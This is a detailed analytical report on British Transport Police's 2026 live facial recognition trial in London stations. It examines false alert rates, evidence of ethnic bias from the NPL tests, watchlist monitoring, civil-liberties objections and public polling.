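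A single figure for "accuracy" is even less informative. With ten wanted people in the crowd, the software makes about seven mistakes (five false alerts and two misses), so it classifies about 99.99 per cent of faces correctly. A system that never issued an alert would also score 99.99 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the ten wanted people.

British Transport Police says in its policy that the false alert rate should generally be no higher than one in 1,000. At that rate, the half-million faces it scanned could have produced 500 false alerts, or about 28 per deployment. At the same rate, the Met would have had about 3,100 false alerts alongside its 2,067 true ones in the year to September 2025, so a force could meet this standard even if 60 per cent of its alerts were wrong.

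The Met's real results on London's streets were much better. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) puts the false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent of faces, and about 0.5 per cent of alerts were false. According to South West Londoner, the false share of the Met's alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

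BTP's false alert rate per face looks slightly lower than the Met's, but it is based on only one false alert, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 90,000 to one in 20 million. If each traveller is counted twice on average, the risk per traveller is twice the published rate.

Neither rate measures how a mistake affects the person flagged. The Metropolitan Police said that of the ten people its cameras wrongly flagged that year, officers did not stop four, spoke to the other six for under five minutes and arrested none. South West Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match in February 2024, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

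### The test behind the 0.64 setting

BTP's main evidence for its threshold is the NPL test of NeoFace V4, which Mansfield published in March 2023. The Met and South Wales Police commissioned it with Home Office money, partly to find out whether the software works equally well for different groups.

The test watchlist was far longer than any the police had used, because false matches against a normal list would have been too rare to compare between groups. It held about 30,000 custody images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people. To have more people in these three main groups, Mansfield left people of mixed or other ethnicity out of the comparison, so the test gives no separate results for them.

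The table shows how often the software recognised volunteers who were on the list, and how often it wrongly matched volunteers to somebody else. The last two columns are Mansfield's estimates for watchlists of a more realistic length.

| Threshold | Passes recognised | False matches, list of 178,000 | Estimate, list of 10,000 | Estimate, list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |
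| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |

Looser face-detection settings raised recognition at a match threshold of 0.60 from 85 to 89 per cent and false matches from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent. Both results were much better than those of earlier versions of NeoFace, which recognised about 72 per cent of passes and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000, even with lists of only 2,000 to 4,000 images.

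Mansfield expected one or two false alerts per day of deployment at a threshold of 0.62 with a watchlist of 10,000. The Met later recorded ten false alerts in 203 deployments, so that estimate seems to have been too high. A higher threshold, newer software or the way the Met counts faces and alerts might explain the difference.

### Who the software wrongly matched

Mansfield also counted how many volunteers in each group the software wrongly matched at least once.

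| Threshold | All | Asian | Black | White | Women | Men | Under 21 | 21–30 | 31–42 | Over 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 17 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system performed about equally well for women and men. Black volunteers made 29 per cent of the passes but were 22 of the 33 people wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.56, a difference too large to put down to chance. People aged 21 to 30 made about a quarter of the passes but made up more than half of those wrongly matched.

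Raising the threshold to 0.60 clearly made false matches rarer, but there is no sign that it spread them more evenly. Black volunteers were still four of the six people wrongly matched, much the same share as before. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant, but if the software were equally likely to mismatch anyone, four or more of the six would be Black only about 6 per cent of the time, just above the conventional 5 per cent cut-off.

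Mansfield counted the system as equitable if the groups' results did not differ, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it made virtually no difference in practice. Under the second criterion, a system is more likely to count as equitable in a small test than in a large one, because a small test is less likely to detect a real difference. The third criterion is more persuasive at high thresholds, because if the software hardly ever flags the wrong person, even unequal error rates harm few people.

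### Did the test show "no ethnicity bias"?

British Transport Police wrote in its data protection assessment that independent testing had shown the 0.64 setting "to provide no ethnicity bias in any alerts by the system". Mansfield's narrower finding was that the software wrongly matched none of the volunteers at 0.64, so the false match rate was zero for every group in the test.

A result of zero false matches cannot show that the groups would have equal rates in a larger crowd. When an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Black volunteers made roughly 1,160 passes, so the upper limit for Black travellers is about 0.26 per cent with 178,000 images, or about one in 69,000 when scaled down to 1,000 images. The same calculation gives a limit of about one in 107,000 for white travellers. Both limits are too low because the passes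 were not independent, as each volunteer walked past about ten times and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others.

In the separate test with still photographs, only one volunteer scored above 0.64 when compared with a stranger. She was a Black woman aged between 21 and 30, but a single case is little evidence of a pattern.

BTP's claim about "any alerts" also covers true alerts, which depend on how well the software recognises people on the list. Mansfield published recognition rates by group only for a threshold of 0.60, and warned that the differences between groups could change at other thresholds.

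| Group | Passes recognised at 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% |
| Asian men | 90% |
| Black women | 83% |
| Black men | 90% |
| White women | 89% |
| White men | 88% |
| Under 21 | 84% |
| 21–30 | 87% |
| 31–42 | 91% |
| Over 42 | 93% |

The software missed Black women on 17 per cent of their passes and everyone else on about 10 per cent. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 14 percentage points. But Mansfield compared many groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and one or two results near the 5 per cent threshold would be expected even if the software treated everyone alike.

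Missing a wanted person matters less to that person than to their victims, and missing a person at risk matters to the person officers are trying to find. If Black women's scores tend to be lower, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 could widen the gap in recognition while reducing the false alerts that fall mostly on Black people. BTP's data protection assessment mentions only the benefit, saying that higher thresholds "may reduce bias and improve fairness".

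British Transport Police (BTP) described the results more carefully in its August equality assessment, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It reported that Black women had the lowest recognition rate, though the difference was not significant, and that the software recognised people under 20 less well. It also presented its threshold of 0.64 as proof that it was exceeding the NPL's recommendation of at least 0.60. This is a fair point about false alerts, but it does not address misses.

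### How much does the evidence cover BTP's own software?

British Transport Police (BTP) uses two names for the algorithm. Its equality assessment also describes the NPL study as if it had been designed to settle doubts about BTP's own system, and lists the questions the study "will answer", although the results were already three years old. BTP may have taken this passage from another force's paperwork.

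British Transport Police (BTP) writes that it has "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice". Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* quotes the same words from an Essex Police assessment that Big Brother Watch obtained and criticised. The two forces use software from different companies, so the shared wording is no evidence that either examined its own system. Shared templates are normal in policing, though, and the sentence may be true of both forces.

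BTP also relies on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019 NIST could not detect a difference in false matches between demographic groups for one of NEC's algorithms. In April 2025 NEC announced that it had come first in a NIST test using still photographs of 12 million people, with an error rate of 0.07 per cent. These are good results, from far larger samples than Mansfield's. However, the 2019 finding concerns an older algorithm, and the 2025 figure is not broken down by demographic group. Neither test involved people walking past a camera in a crowd.

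Some of the academic research that British Transport Police cites as a warning is also a poor match for the trial. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, but it tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, not software that tells one person from another.

BTP has no test results for some groups. It accepts that the software may be less accurate for people whose faces have changed through injury, surgery or gender transition. The Gold Commander must approve adding such people to a watchlist. This may reduce errors about the people BTP is looking for, but it doesn't protect a passer-by with a facial disfigurement whom the software might confuse with someone else.

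### Newer tests of other systems

The most relevant tests of 2025 and 2026 were of Corsight Apollo 4, the software Essex Police uses for live scanning. The force commissioned one study from the University of Cambridge and another from the National Physical Laboratory (2026). The laboratory reused its NeoFace footage and reported in March 2026.

Both studies found that the software was better at recognising Black men than any other group, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the NPL's. Neither study found that the software wrongly flagged any group disproportionately. With NeoFace, Asian women had the highest recognition rate and Black men were close to the average, so a finding about one company's software cannot be assumed to apply to another's.

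Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people. The study found that the software was better at correctly identifying Black people who were on the watchlist, though "target" could suggest that it mistook innocent Black people for suspects. The difference is still an inequality, because if a Black man and a white man who are both wanted for burglary walk past the cameras, the Black man is more likely to be arrested. But the remedy is to make the software better at recognising everyone else, which is a different problem from false alerts.

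The force then took advice from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, and set the threshold at 55 on Corsight's own scale. Taylor advised that lowering it to 51 might not be worth it, because it would bring 1.7 per cent more identifications but also 0.23 per cent more false alarms. The first percentage applies to wanted people and the second to everyone else scanned. If both are percentage points, then in a crowd of 100,000 with ten wanted people, the lower threshold would find an average of 0.17 more wanted people and wrongly flag another 230 people. A shorter watchlist than the one behind Taylor's figure would produce far fewer false alarms, but they could still outnumber the extra wanted people found.

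Essex Police says its supplier has improved the algorithm since the studies, so the published results may already be out of date for Essex. Two further NPL tests cover software for searching stored images, neither of which is used on BTP's mast. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which searches the Police National Database. The Home Office has published a summary of the other test, which covered IDEMIA's MBSS, the software chosen for a new national matching service.

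As of 5 December 2026, no newer British test of NeoFace with results by ethnic group has been found, so BTP's evidence on how its software performs on different groups in a moving crowd dates from the summer of 2022.

### Eight of the Met's ten false alerts

The Met's deployments provide more recent evidence about NEC's software. Eight of the ten people the force's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met said in its annual report, quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, that this came from "a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

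Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. Suppose the software is equally likely to wrongly flag anyone, and a fraction p of the faces belong to Black people. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people is then:

P(8 or more) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
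|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% (about 1 in 260,000) |
| 20% | 0.008% (about 1 in 13,000) |
| 27% | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

In the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black, as were about 27 per cent of people in Lewisham, the borough with the highest share. If either figure matched the share of Black people among the faces scanned, chance would be a very poor explanation for the imbalance. The imbalance would not be significant at the 5 per cent level only if Black people made up at least 49 per cent of the faces scanned. A stricter test that also counts equally extreme results in the other direction lowers that threshold to about 44 per cent.

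The Met's conclusion therefore holds only if nearly half the faces scanned were Black. That is possible at some places and times, such as parts of Notting Hill Carnival, where the Met used the cameras in August 2025, but it is hard to believe of more than three million faces across 203 deployments. An ethnic breakdown of the people scanned could settle the matter, but none has surfaced.

The Met may have compared the ten people with something else, such as the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. If so, the statement could be correct, but it wouldn't compare the risks to innocent passers-by. Even if the false alerts matched the make-up of the watchlists exactly, an innocent Black passer-by would still be at greater risk than an innocent white one.

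Ten cases are too few to measure the gap exactly, but the calculation already allows for that, so the small number of cases is not a reason to dismiss the gap. A better objection is that the ten may not be independent. If one poor photograph on the watchlist set off several of the alerts, they would be weaker evidence than ten separate errors.

If 20 per cent of the faces were Black, the software wrongly flagged about one in 79,000 Black faces and one in 1.26 million others. The risk to a Black passer-by would have been 16 times as high, though still small. Because there were so few cases, the true ratio could be much lower, perhaps around three. Mansfield also found a higher rate of false matches for Black faces at lower thresholds, which makes a real difference more likely than either set of figures would alone.

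### Software, watchlists and stations

Software that is less accurate for some groups is only one possible cause of these figures. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the system most easily confuses similar faces. So does the location, which determines who walks past the camera.

These causes multiply, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the software is twice as likely to confuse two Black faces as two white ones. Police then double the number of Black people on the watchlist, which roughly doubles the number of faces a Black traveller might be mistaken for. They also move the camera to a station where twice as many of the passengers are Black. The number of Black passengers wrongly flagged is now about eight times (2 × 2 × 2) what it would have been with fair software, the original list and the original station. A test of the software alone would detect only the first doubling.

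To show how the watchlist affects false match rates, Mansfield estimated them for two imaginary lists. One had 10,000 people, in proportion to the Met's arrests, and the other had 1,000, in proportion to arrests in South Wales. Both estimates used the same software and volunteers. These are the estimates at a threshold of 0.56, where there were enough false matches to compare.

| Group | Met-style list of 10,000 | South Wales-style list of 1,000 |
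|---|---|---|
| Asian women | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian men | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Black women | 1 in 920 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| Black men | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| White women | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| White men | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

Black women had the highest risk of a false match with the Met-style list, while white men had the highest risk with the South Wales-style list. The estimates rest on few errors, especially for the shorter list, but they show that a force cannot call its system fair based on the algorithm alone.

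The watchlist also determines whom the software correctly identifies. British Transport Police (BTP) builds it mainly from custody images, so any imbalance in arrests can carry over into the list. BTP acknowledges this for sex and expects its lists to contain more men than women, because 78 per cent of people dealt with by the criminal justice system in 2023 were male. It gives no equivalent figure for race, and its assessment of race concentrates on how well the software recognises different faces.

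Choosing stations by crime figures is a reasonable way to look for offenders, but these figures partly reflect where police already patrol and whom they stop. Passengers at heavily policed stations will pass the cameras more often, whatever their own conduct. The British Transport Police data protection assessment requires the authorising officer to consider whether the place or time of a deployment could affect one group disproportionately. To do this well, the officer needs to know who uses the station.

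### What BTP monitors

British Transport Police (BTP) has made several promises about monitoring that are not fully consistent with each other. BTP says in its policy that it "will monitor the demographic representation of its watchlists". If a list is disproportionate, the authorising officer can ask for a further assessment of the effect on local communities, or for more meetings with them, before approving the deployment.

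However, the February data protection assessment shows that British Transport Police (BTP) kept no such breakdown and was still building its dashboard. So when the cameras first went live, BTP had promised to monitor its lists but had not finished the tool for doing so. As of 5 December 2026, BTP does not appear to have announced that the dashboard is ready.

BTP said it did not keep the breakdown because it would not change the need for police to find anyone on the list. A burglar is no less wanted because many others on the list are of the same ethnicity, but monitoring is meant to reveal patterns across the whole list, such as whether BTP's choice of offences or stations keeps producing lists dominated by one group. A total for each group would show this without naming anyone.

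By August, British Transport Police (BTP) had added that Silver Commanders would review each list and could cancel the operation if the list's make-up was "disproportionate to the operational environment". This is a stronger safeguard than the policy's extra meetings, but BTP does not say how large an imbalance would justify cancelling, or how a commander would find out who normally uses the station. BTP could estimate this by sampling the mast's footage before deleting it. In the NPL test, staff counted the crowd in one minute of every half-hour of video. Judging ethnicity by eye is unreliable, but even a rough count would give commanders something to compare the list with.

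British Transport Police (BTP) says it will examine false alerts for trends, but one alert in six months is too few to show a trend. It also describes its tests with staff volunteers as a guard against bias. These tests can measure how well the system recognises people, but volunteers would have to walk past the cameras many times to reveal a difference between groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between Black women and other volunteers in Mansfield's test, BTP would need around 370 passes by each group, and more if the same few people made repeated passes.

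British Transport Police's independent advisers raised the risk of bias in November and December 2025, and TfL's disability advisory group asked about accuracy for different ethnic groups in June 2026. Each time, BTP referred them to independent tests of the algorithm, chiefly the NPL's. When TfL's taskforce on hate crime and violence against women asked who would scrutinise the deployments, BTP replied that all monitoring during the pilot was internal, and that it would consider the recommendations of the London mayor's policing ethics panel if it adopted LFR permanently. BTP's policy gives the British Transport Police Authority a role in reviewing the technology at public meetings, but the authority can review only the figures BTP collects.

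The assessment lists BTP's youth advisory group among those consulted, but leaves the date, the group's comments and BTP's response blank. Young people's views would have been useful, since the software recognised under-21s less well than older people in the NPL test.

BTP could also check each watchlist for bias before using it. Mansfield suggested using the software's bulk search to run photographs of test volunteers from different groups against the actual list and see whether some groups get more false matches than others. This would measure the combined effect of the algorithm and the list, and BTP would not have to record the ethnicity of anyone on the list.

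## Does scanning every passenger treat the public like suspects?

When the trial reached the Underground, Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called LFR "error-ridden" technology that "treats the public like suspects and turns us into walking ID cards". Big Brother Watch published her statement on 12 August 2026. TechRadar's headline the day before had attributed the words about suspects to "privacy groups", but the article names only Big Brother Watch.

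Carlo also said the expansion would capture millions of innocent people's faces. The trial alone will probably not scan that many. At the mainline rate of about 28,000 faces per deployment, BTP would need more than 70 deployments to scan two million, and it made 18 between February and July. But the claim is realistic for LFR in London as a whole, since the Met's cameras scanned over three million faces in a year.

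Her complaint about suspicion is separate from her complaint about errors, because software that never made a mistake would still compare every passenger with the watchlist.

### The argument about suspicion

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The software checks everyone who walks through the zone of recognition against a police list.
2. Police should not check a person in this way unless they have some reason to suspect that person.
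3. Most passengers have given police no such reason.
4. Police should therefore not check most of the passengers they scan.

Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, said it was a democratic principle that "people should not be monitored unless there is suspicion of wrongdoing" (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026).

People disagree about whether the scan amounts to a check, and whether such a check needs suspicion. Nobody seriously disputes that most passengers have given police no reason to suspect them. Holgate and Farbey cited an earlier Court of Appeal ruling that the vast majority of people scanned are of no interest to the police.

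### Is the scan really a check?

Defenders of LFR point out that the comparison takes a moment and that the software then deletes the template. The software also never identifies most passengers. When a woman who isn't on the watchlist walks through the zone at Victoria, it finds only that her face does not closely resemble any on the list. An identity card would show an officer her name, so the phrase "walking ID cards" overstates what happens to her.

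But the woman has still been checked, just as a driver who blows zero into a breathalyser has still taken a breath test. The software has to compare her face with the whole watchlist to establish that she isn't on it, and if it had found a match, officers would have considered stopping her. The claim that police keep no record of her is also only partly true, because BTP can keep the mast's video for 31 days.

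On the related question of privacy, Holgate and Farbey explain that the High Court held in 2019 that police interfere with people's right to a private life when they use LFR, but not when they merely photograph people in public. LFR software extracts biometric data and compares it with a list, which is an interference however quickly the data is deleted. But the court considered the interference very limited, and the Court of Appeal later described the effect on a passer-by whom officers don't stop as negligible.

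The Court of Appeal added that this small effect does not carry more weight just because many other people experience it too. That makes sense when a court is deciding whether police have wronged one claimant, but a government deciding whether to allow LFR can reasonably consider the total effect. If BTP charged half a million passengers a penny each, no passenger would have much to complain about, but BTP would still have to justify taking £5,000.

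Holgate and Farbey also said that the intrusion is not directed at passers-by, because police have no interest in their biometrics except when the system makes an error. This is a good reply to Carlo's wording, since an officer who treats someone as a suspect at least wonders whether that person has done something wrong, and no officer wonders this about the woman at Victoria. But she still goes through a check whose only purpose is to find out whether the police are looking for her. Carlo is therefore right if "treats like suspects" describes what the software does to passengers, but not if it describes what officers think of them.

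### The police line-up comparison

In June, Big Brother Watch said that people using London's stations may have been "caught in a digital police line-up, likely without even realising". Jack Coulson, the group's head of advocacy, repeated the comparison when the Met announced cameras for the West End. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, he called it an affront to the idea that people who have done nothing wrong don't have to identify themselves to the police.

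In a British line-up, which police now usually run on video, a witness looks at a suspect and at least eight other people who resemble the suspect. The police know that the others had nothing to do with the crime. Most people in a line-up are therefore not suspects, so comparing the scanning of passengers to a line-up does not show that passengers are suspects.

In other ways, though, a passenger is worse off than the volunteers who stand beside the suspect in a police line-up. They agreed to take part, while she may not have noticed the sign. The police know at once that a volunteer is innocent if a witness picks him by mistake, but officers may stop the passenger and ask who she is if the software makes the same mistake. The line-up comparison supports a complaint about consent better than one about suspicion.

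### Do police need suspicion before they check someone?

Officers already look for wanted people in crowds. Suppose an officer stands at the ticket barriers at Victoria with photographs of ten wanted men and looks at every man who comes through. Few people would say she is treating them all as suspects, and LFR does the same job. It may be fairer in one respect, because an officer acting on instinct may look harder at some kinds of people than others, while the software compares everyone with the same list. The software may still make more errors with some groups than with others.

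The officer can remember only a few faces, so police have to choose carefully whom she looks for, but software doesn't have this limit. At the mainline stations' rate of about 83 faces a minute, a list of 1,000 people would mean 83,000 comparisons a minute. The software also turns each face into biometric data, which the officer doesn't do. These differences are good reasons to worry about how much power LFR gives the police, but weaker reasons to say that police suspect everybody, because making more comparisons doesn't make any one of them more of an accusation.

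Number-plate cameras are a closer comparison. They read the plate of every passing vehicle and check it against police lists, although most drivers have done nothing wrong. In one way they are more intrusive than LFR, because the national system can keep its records for a year, which lets police trace a car's past movements. Anyone who accepts these cameras can't consistently say that police must suspect someone before running any automated check on them.

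Someone can accept automated checks of number plates and still object to automated checks of faces. The law requires a plate so that other people can identify the vehicle, and the plate does not show who is driving. Someone who dislikes number-plate cameras can avoid them by taking the Tube, but they have their face with them however they travel. The Court of Appeal held that live facial recognition is not simply like photography or CCTV, partly because the law treats biometric data as sensitive.

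Airport staff search every passenger without suspecting any of them, and their searches are physically more intrusive than LFR. However, they are looking for weapons that could kill everyone on board, so each passenger benefits directly when the others are searched. BTP uses LFR to look for people, and many of the offences on its list pose no immediate danger to anyone on the train.

Passport control is more like LFR because officers check each traveller's identity against official lists. But a state has a particular interest in who enters the country, and a commuter travelling from Brixton to Victoria doesn't cross a border. The Met has also used LFR at an airport, running it at Heathrow for several hours in November 2025, according to Holgate and Farbey.

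A ticket inspector checks every ticket in a train carriage without suspecting anyone of fare evasion. Passengers accept this because they all have to hold a valid ticket, but they have no similar duty to show that the police aren't looking for them.

In some circumstances, British police can even search people physically without suspecting them. Holgate and Farbey compared two rulings on such powers. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a counter-terrorism power that let officers search people on a hunch. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court accepted a power to search for weapons, because police needed evidence to justify using it and could use it only in a defined area for a limited time.

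The rulings help explain why suspicion matters. Requiring it stops officers from singling out whomever they like, but limits on the place, time and watchlist can also partly prevent this. A ban on all checks without suspicion would therefore be stricter than British law and would also rule out number-plate cameras and ticket inspections.

It is easier to defend a narrower rule that police should not run biometric checks on people going about their daily lives without suspicion or a strong reason to check everyone. By that standard, the case for BTP's trial depends on what the scanning achieves, and by the end of July the software had not recognised anyone on a watchlist. Transport for London said the trial would help show how to use LFR in a "targeted, proportionate way with strict safeguards". Although the watchlist is targeted, the scan covers everyone who walks through the zone.

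### What the critics want

Liberty, a human rights organisation, objects mainly to police using LFR before there is a law to govern it. Its director, Akiko Hart, said in June that the Met should pause its use of LFR until the government's promised legal framework is in place (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Hart's demand would allow LFR under proper rules, but the argument about suspicion would still apply, because a new law would give police no more reason to suspect the woman at Victoria than they have now.

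Garbett's recommendations don't fit easily with her principle. She wants the Met to stop using LFR immediately, but also wants a law limiting it to the most serious crimes. Under such a law, police looking for a murderer could still scan thousands of people they did not suspect. Garbett may see the law as second best, or she may think finding a murderer justifies an exception. If she accepts exceptions, the question becomes how serious the crime must be, and BTP's case is weaker because its rules allow it to look for people over bicycle theft and graffiti.

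Benali Hamdache, another Green member of the London Assembly, told Jaffer that the Met and BTP needed stronger protections against "overreach and abuse". He also said that police use LFR "without any safeguards in place", but BTP has rules on authorising deployments and reviewing alerts. A fairer complaint is that BTP wrote most of these safeguards itself and monitors its own compliance.

### Do people change their behaviour?

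A camera can also do harm by discouraging people from going somewhere or saying something, which campaigners call a chilling effect. This concern is most serious at protests. The Met first used LFR at a London protest in May, during an anti-immigration march, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Met said it had intelligence that someone attending might threaten public safety. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch (2026) predicted that using LFR at protests would "put many people off expressing their views".

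There is little direct evidence either way. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied surveillance technology at protests and noted that research on how it affects activists and police is limited.

Most of the available studies concern other kinds of surveillance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a 2016 Wayne State University study of online speech. The study found that people who knew they were under surveillance and thought it unjustified were less willing to speak out, even when they expected others to agree with them. ASIS also quoted a Brooklyn imam who said some worshippers prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. These examples make a chilling effect plausible, but a long-term camera outside a mosque may worry people far more than a mast placed in a station for five hours.

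The London Policing Ethics Panel's *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition* (2019) includes a survey of just over 1,000 Londoners. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38 per cent said they would stay away from events where police used LFR. That would be a large effect if they did, but people often don't do what they tell a survey they would, especially if it means missing something they want to attend.

People can also change their behaviour without staying away. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests* describes students who covered their faces at campus demonstrations so that cameras could not identify them. A count of attendance would not measure this effect.

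Commuters are probably less likely than protesters to stay away because of the cameras, since they have to get to work. But many people reach a demonstration by Tube, so using facial recognition at a nearby station on the same day could discourage them from attending, even if police used no cameras at the protest.

TfL could use its ticket-gate records to compare passenger numbers at Victoria during a deployment with those for the same hours in other weeks. It could then check whether similar stations without LFR saw the same change. This would show whether many passengers stayed away, but not whether a small group did, such as people without secure immigration status. TfL could find out more about such groups by adding a question about avoidance to its planned survey on how safe passengers feel.

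### Is facial recognition spreading?

Carlo said police now use LFR routinely instead of reserving it for exceptional cases. Critics fear that each new use makes the next one easier, so that the public gradually accepts a level of surveillance it would have rejected if it had been introduced all at once. The evidence from London is strong that LFR has spread to new places, but weaker that it has spread to more offences and longer watchlists.

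British Transport Police did not use live facial recognition at the start of 2026. Within six months, the force had moved the technology from mainline stations to the Underground, although the software had produced no true alerts.

The Met is expanding its use of live facial recognition faster. In its Croydon pilot, it ran 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026 with cameras at two sites on the high street. In June it announced that it would put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year and introduce them across London more quickly from 2027, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

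By October, the plan included cameras on Oxford Street from December, according to press reports collected in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The total number of cameras is uncertain. Foot reported that the Met planned dozens in central London, while the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported hundreds on Oxford Street alone.

Some press reports call the Oxford Street cameras permanent. The Metropolitan Police said it could move the cameras in its West End plan as crime patterns changed, and that in Croydon it switched them on only when officers were present. That is an important limit on scanning. But once cameras are on the lampposts, the Met can run more deployments without sending a van, and it could run them all day without new equipment if it changed its policy.

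In February, in reply to Garbett's questions, the Mayor of London confirmed a six-month police pilot of about 100 handheld facial recognition devices, costing around £763,000, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). At the time, the Met still stated on its website that it did not use them. On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) said the Met had announced that 100 officers were now trying the technology on the streets.

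Someone scanned with a handheld device has more reason to feel like a suspect than someone walking past a camera mast, because an officer has chosen them and is trying to find out who they are. But the officer may also have a specific reason for choosing that person, which the operator of a mast doesn't have for each passer-by.

Watchlists show less sign of growth. The Met's lists held about 10,000 to 17,000 people in 2023 and 2024, according to Holgate and Farbey, and about 16,800 in January 2026. BTP has tightened one of its rules by excluding children under 13.

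The expansion is not necessarily bad. The Met can argue that it chose to take cameras to the West End because they led to arrests in Croydon, which is different from letting their use spread unnoticed. However, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, noted in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the Met had not released its full evaluation of the pilot. The force told Statewatch that the information would appear in its annual report around October, some four months after it announced the West End plan.

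Essex Police paused its LFR deployments over a study of bias, which is evidence that the spread of LFR is not inevitable. But government funding favours expansion. The Home Office's plans from January include £11.6 million for LFR and £26 million for a national facial recognition system, according to Computer Weekly.

The courts are unlikely to stop a gradual expansion before it happens. Holgate and Farbey declined to speculate about what might follow from permanent cameras or from linking LFR to CCTV. Judges can rule on each new use once police have adopted it, but only Parliament can decide in advance how widely police should use LFR.

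### What do Londoners think?

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said in June that "around 80 per cent of Londoners" support the force's use of facial recognition. The Met's announcement doesn't say who carried out the survey, when, how many people they asked or what the question was.

The research company Opinium polled Londoners earlier in 2026 for Face Int, a company that sells facial verification. Jaffer reported that 70 per cent supported some police use of facial recognition, and 72 per cent wanted the public to have a say in how it is used. More than half said it should be used only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. If everyone who wanted those conditions was among the 70 per cent, fewer than 20 per cent of Londoners supported police use without them.

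The poll also found widespread concern:

- Two-thirds of Londoners worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people.
- 62 per cent were concerned about how images of faces would be stored.
- Half saw a risk of racial bias.
- 66 per cent thought the technology was a step towards a surveillance society, according to Computer Weekly.

Computer Weekly reported a total sample of 2,000 UK adults, but neither article says how many lived in London. If London's share of the sample matched its 13 per cent share of the population, about 260 did, and the margin of error for their answers is about six percentage points. Face Int also has a commercial interest in the results. It calls itself "privacy-first", so it benefits if people accept facial recognition but worry about how other companies and the police handle their data.

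| Survey | People asked | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Policing Ethics Panel, 2019 | Just over 1,000 Londoners | Police use of LFR in general | 57% |
| London Policing Ethics Panel, 2019 | The same people | Police use of LFR to find serious offenders | 83% |
| Opinium for Face Int, 2026 | Londoners in a sample of 2,000 UK adults | Some police use of facial recognition | 70% |
| Met, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | About 80% |

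Differences in wording could account for most of the gap between the results. In the ethics panel's survey, support among the same respondents was 26 percentage points higher when the question mentioned serious offenders. A separate survey, quoted by Loucaides in *An end to privacy*, found that 59 per cent of UK adults supported police use of facial recognition in public spaces, which is close to the panel's result for LFR in general. If the Met's question mentioned wanted criminals, a figure of 80 per cent would be unsurprising.

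Both sides have read too much into the figures. Rowley said that public support reflects "a simple truth: it works", but most people have no way of knowing how well LFR works. Support for the Met's cameras is also no evidence about BTP's. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that the vast majority of people oppose "being treated like guinea pigs". The poll found that most Londoners want a say, but also that most support some police use of the technology.

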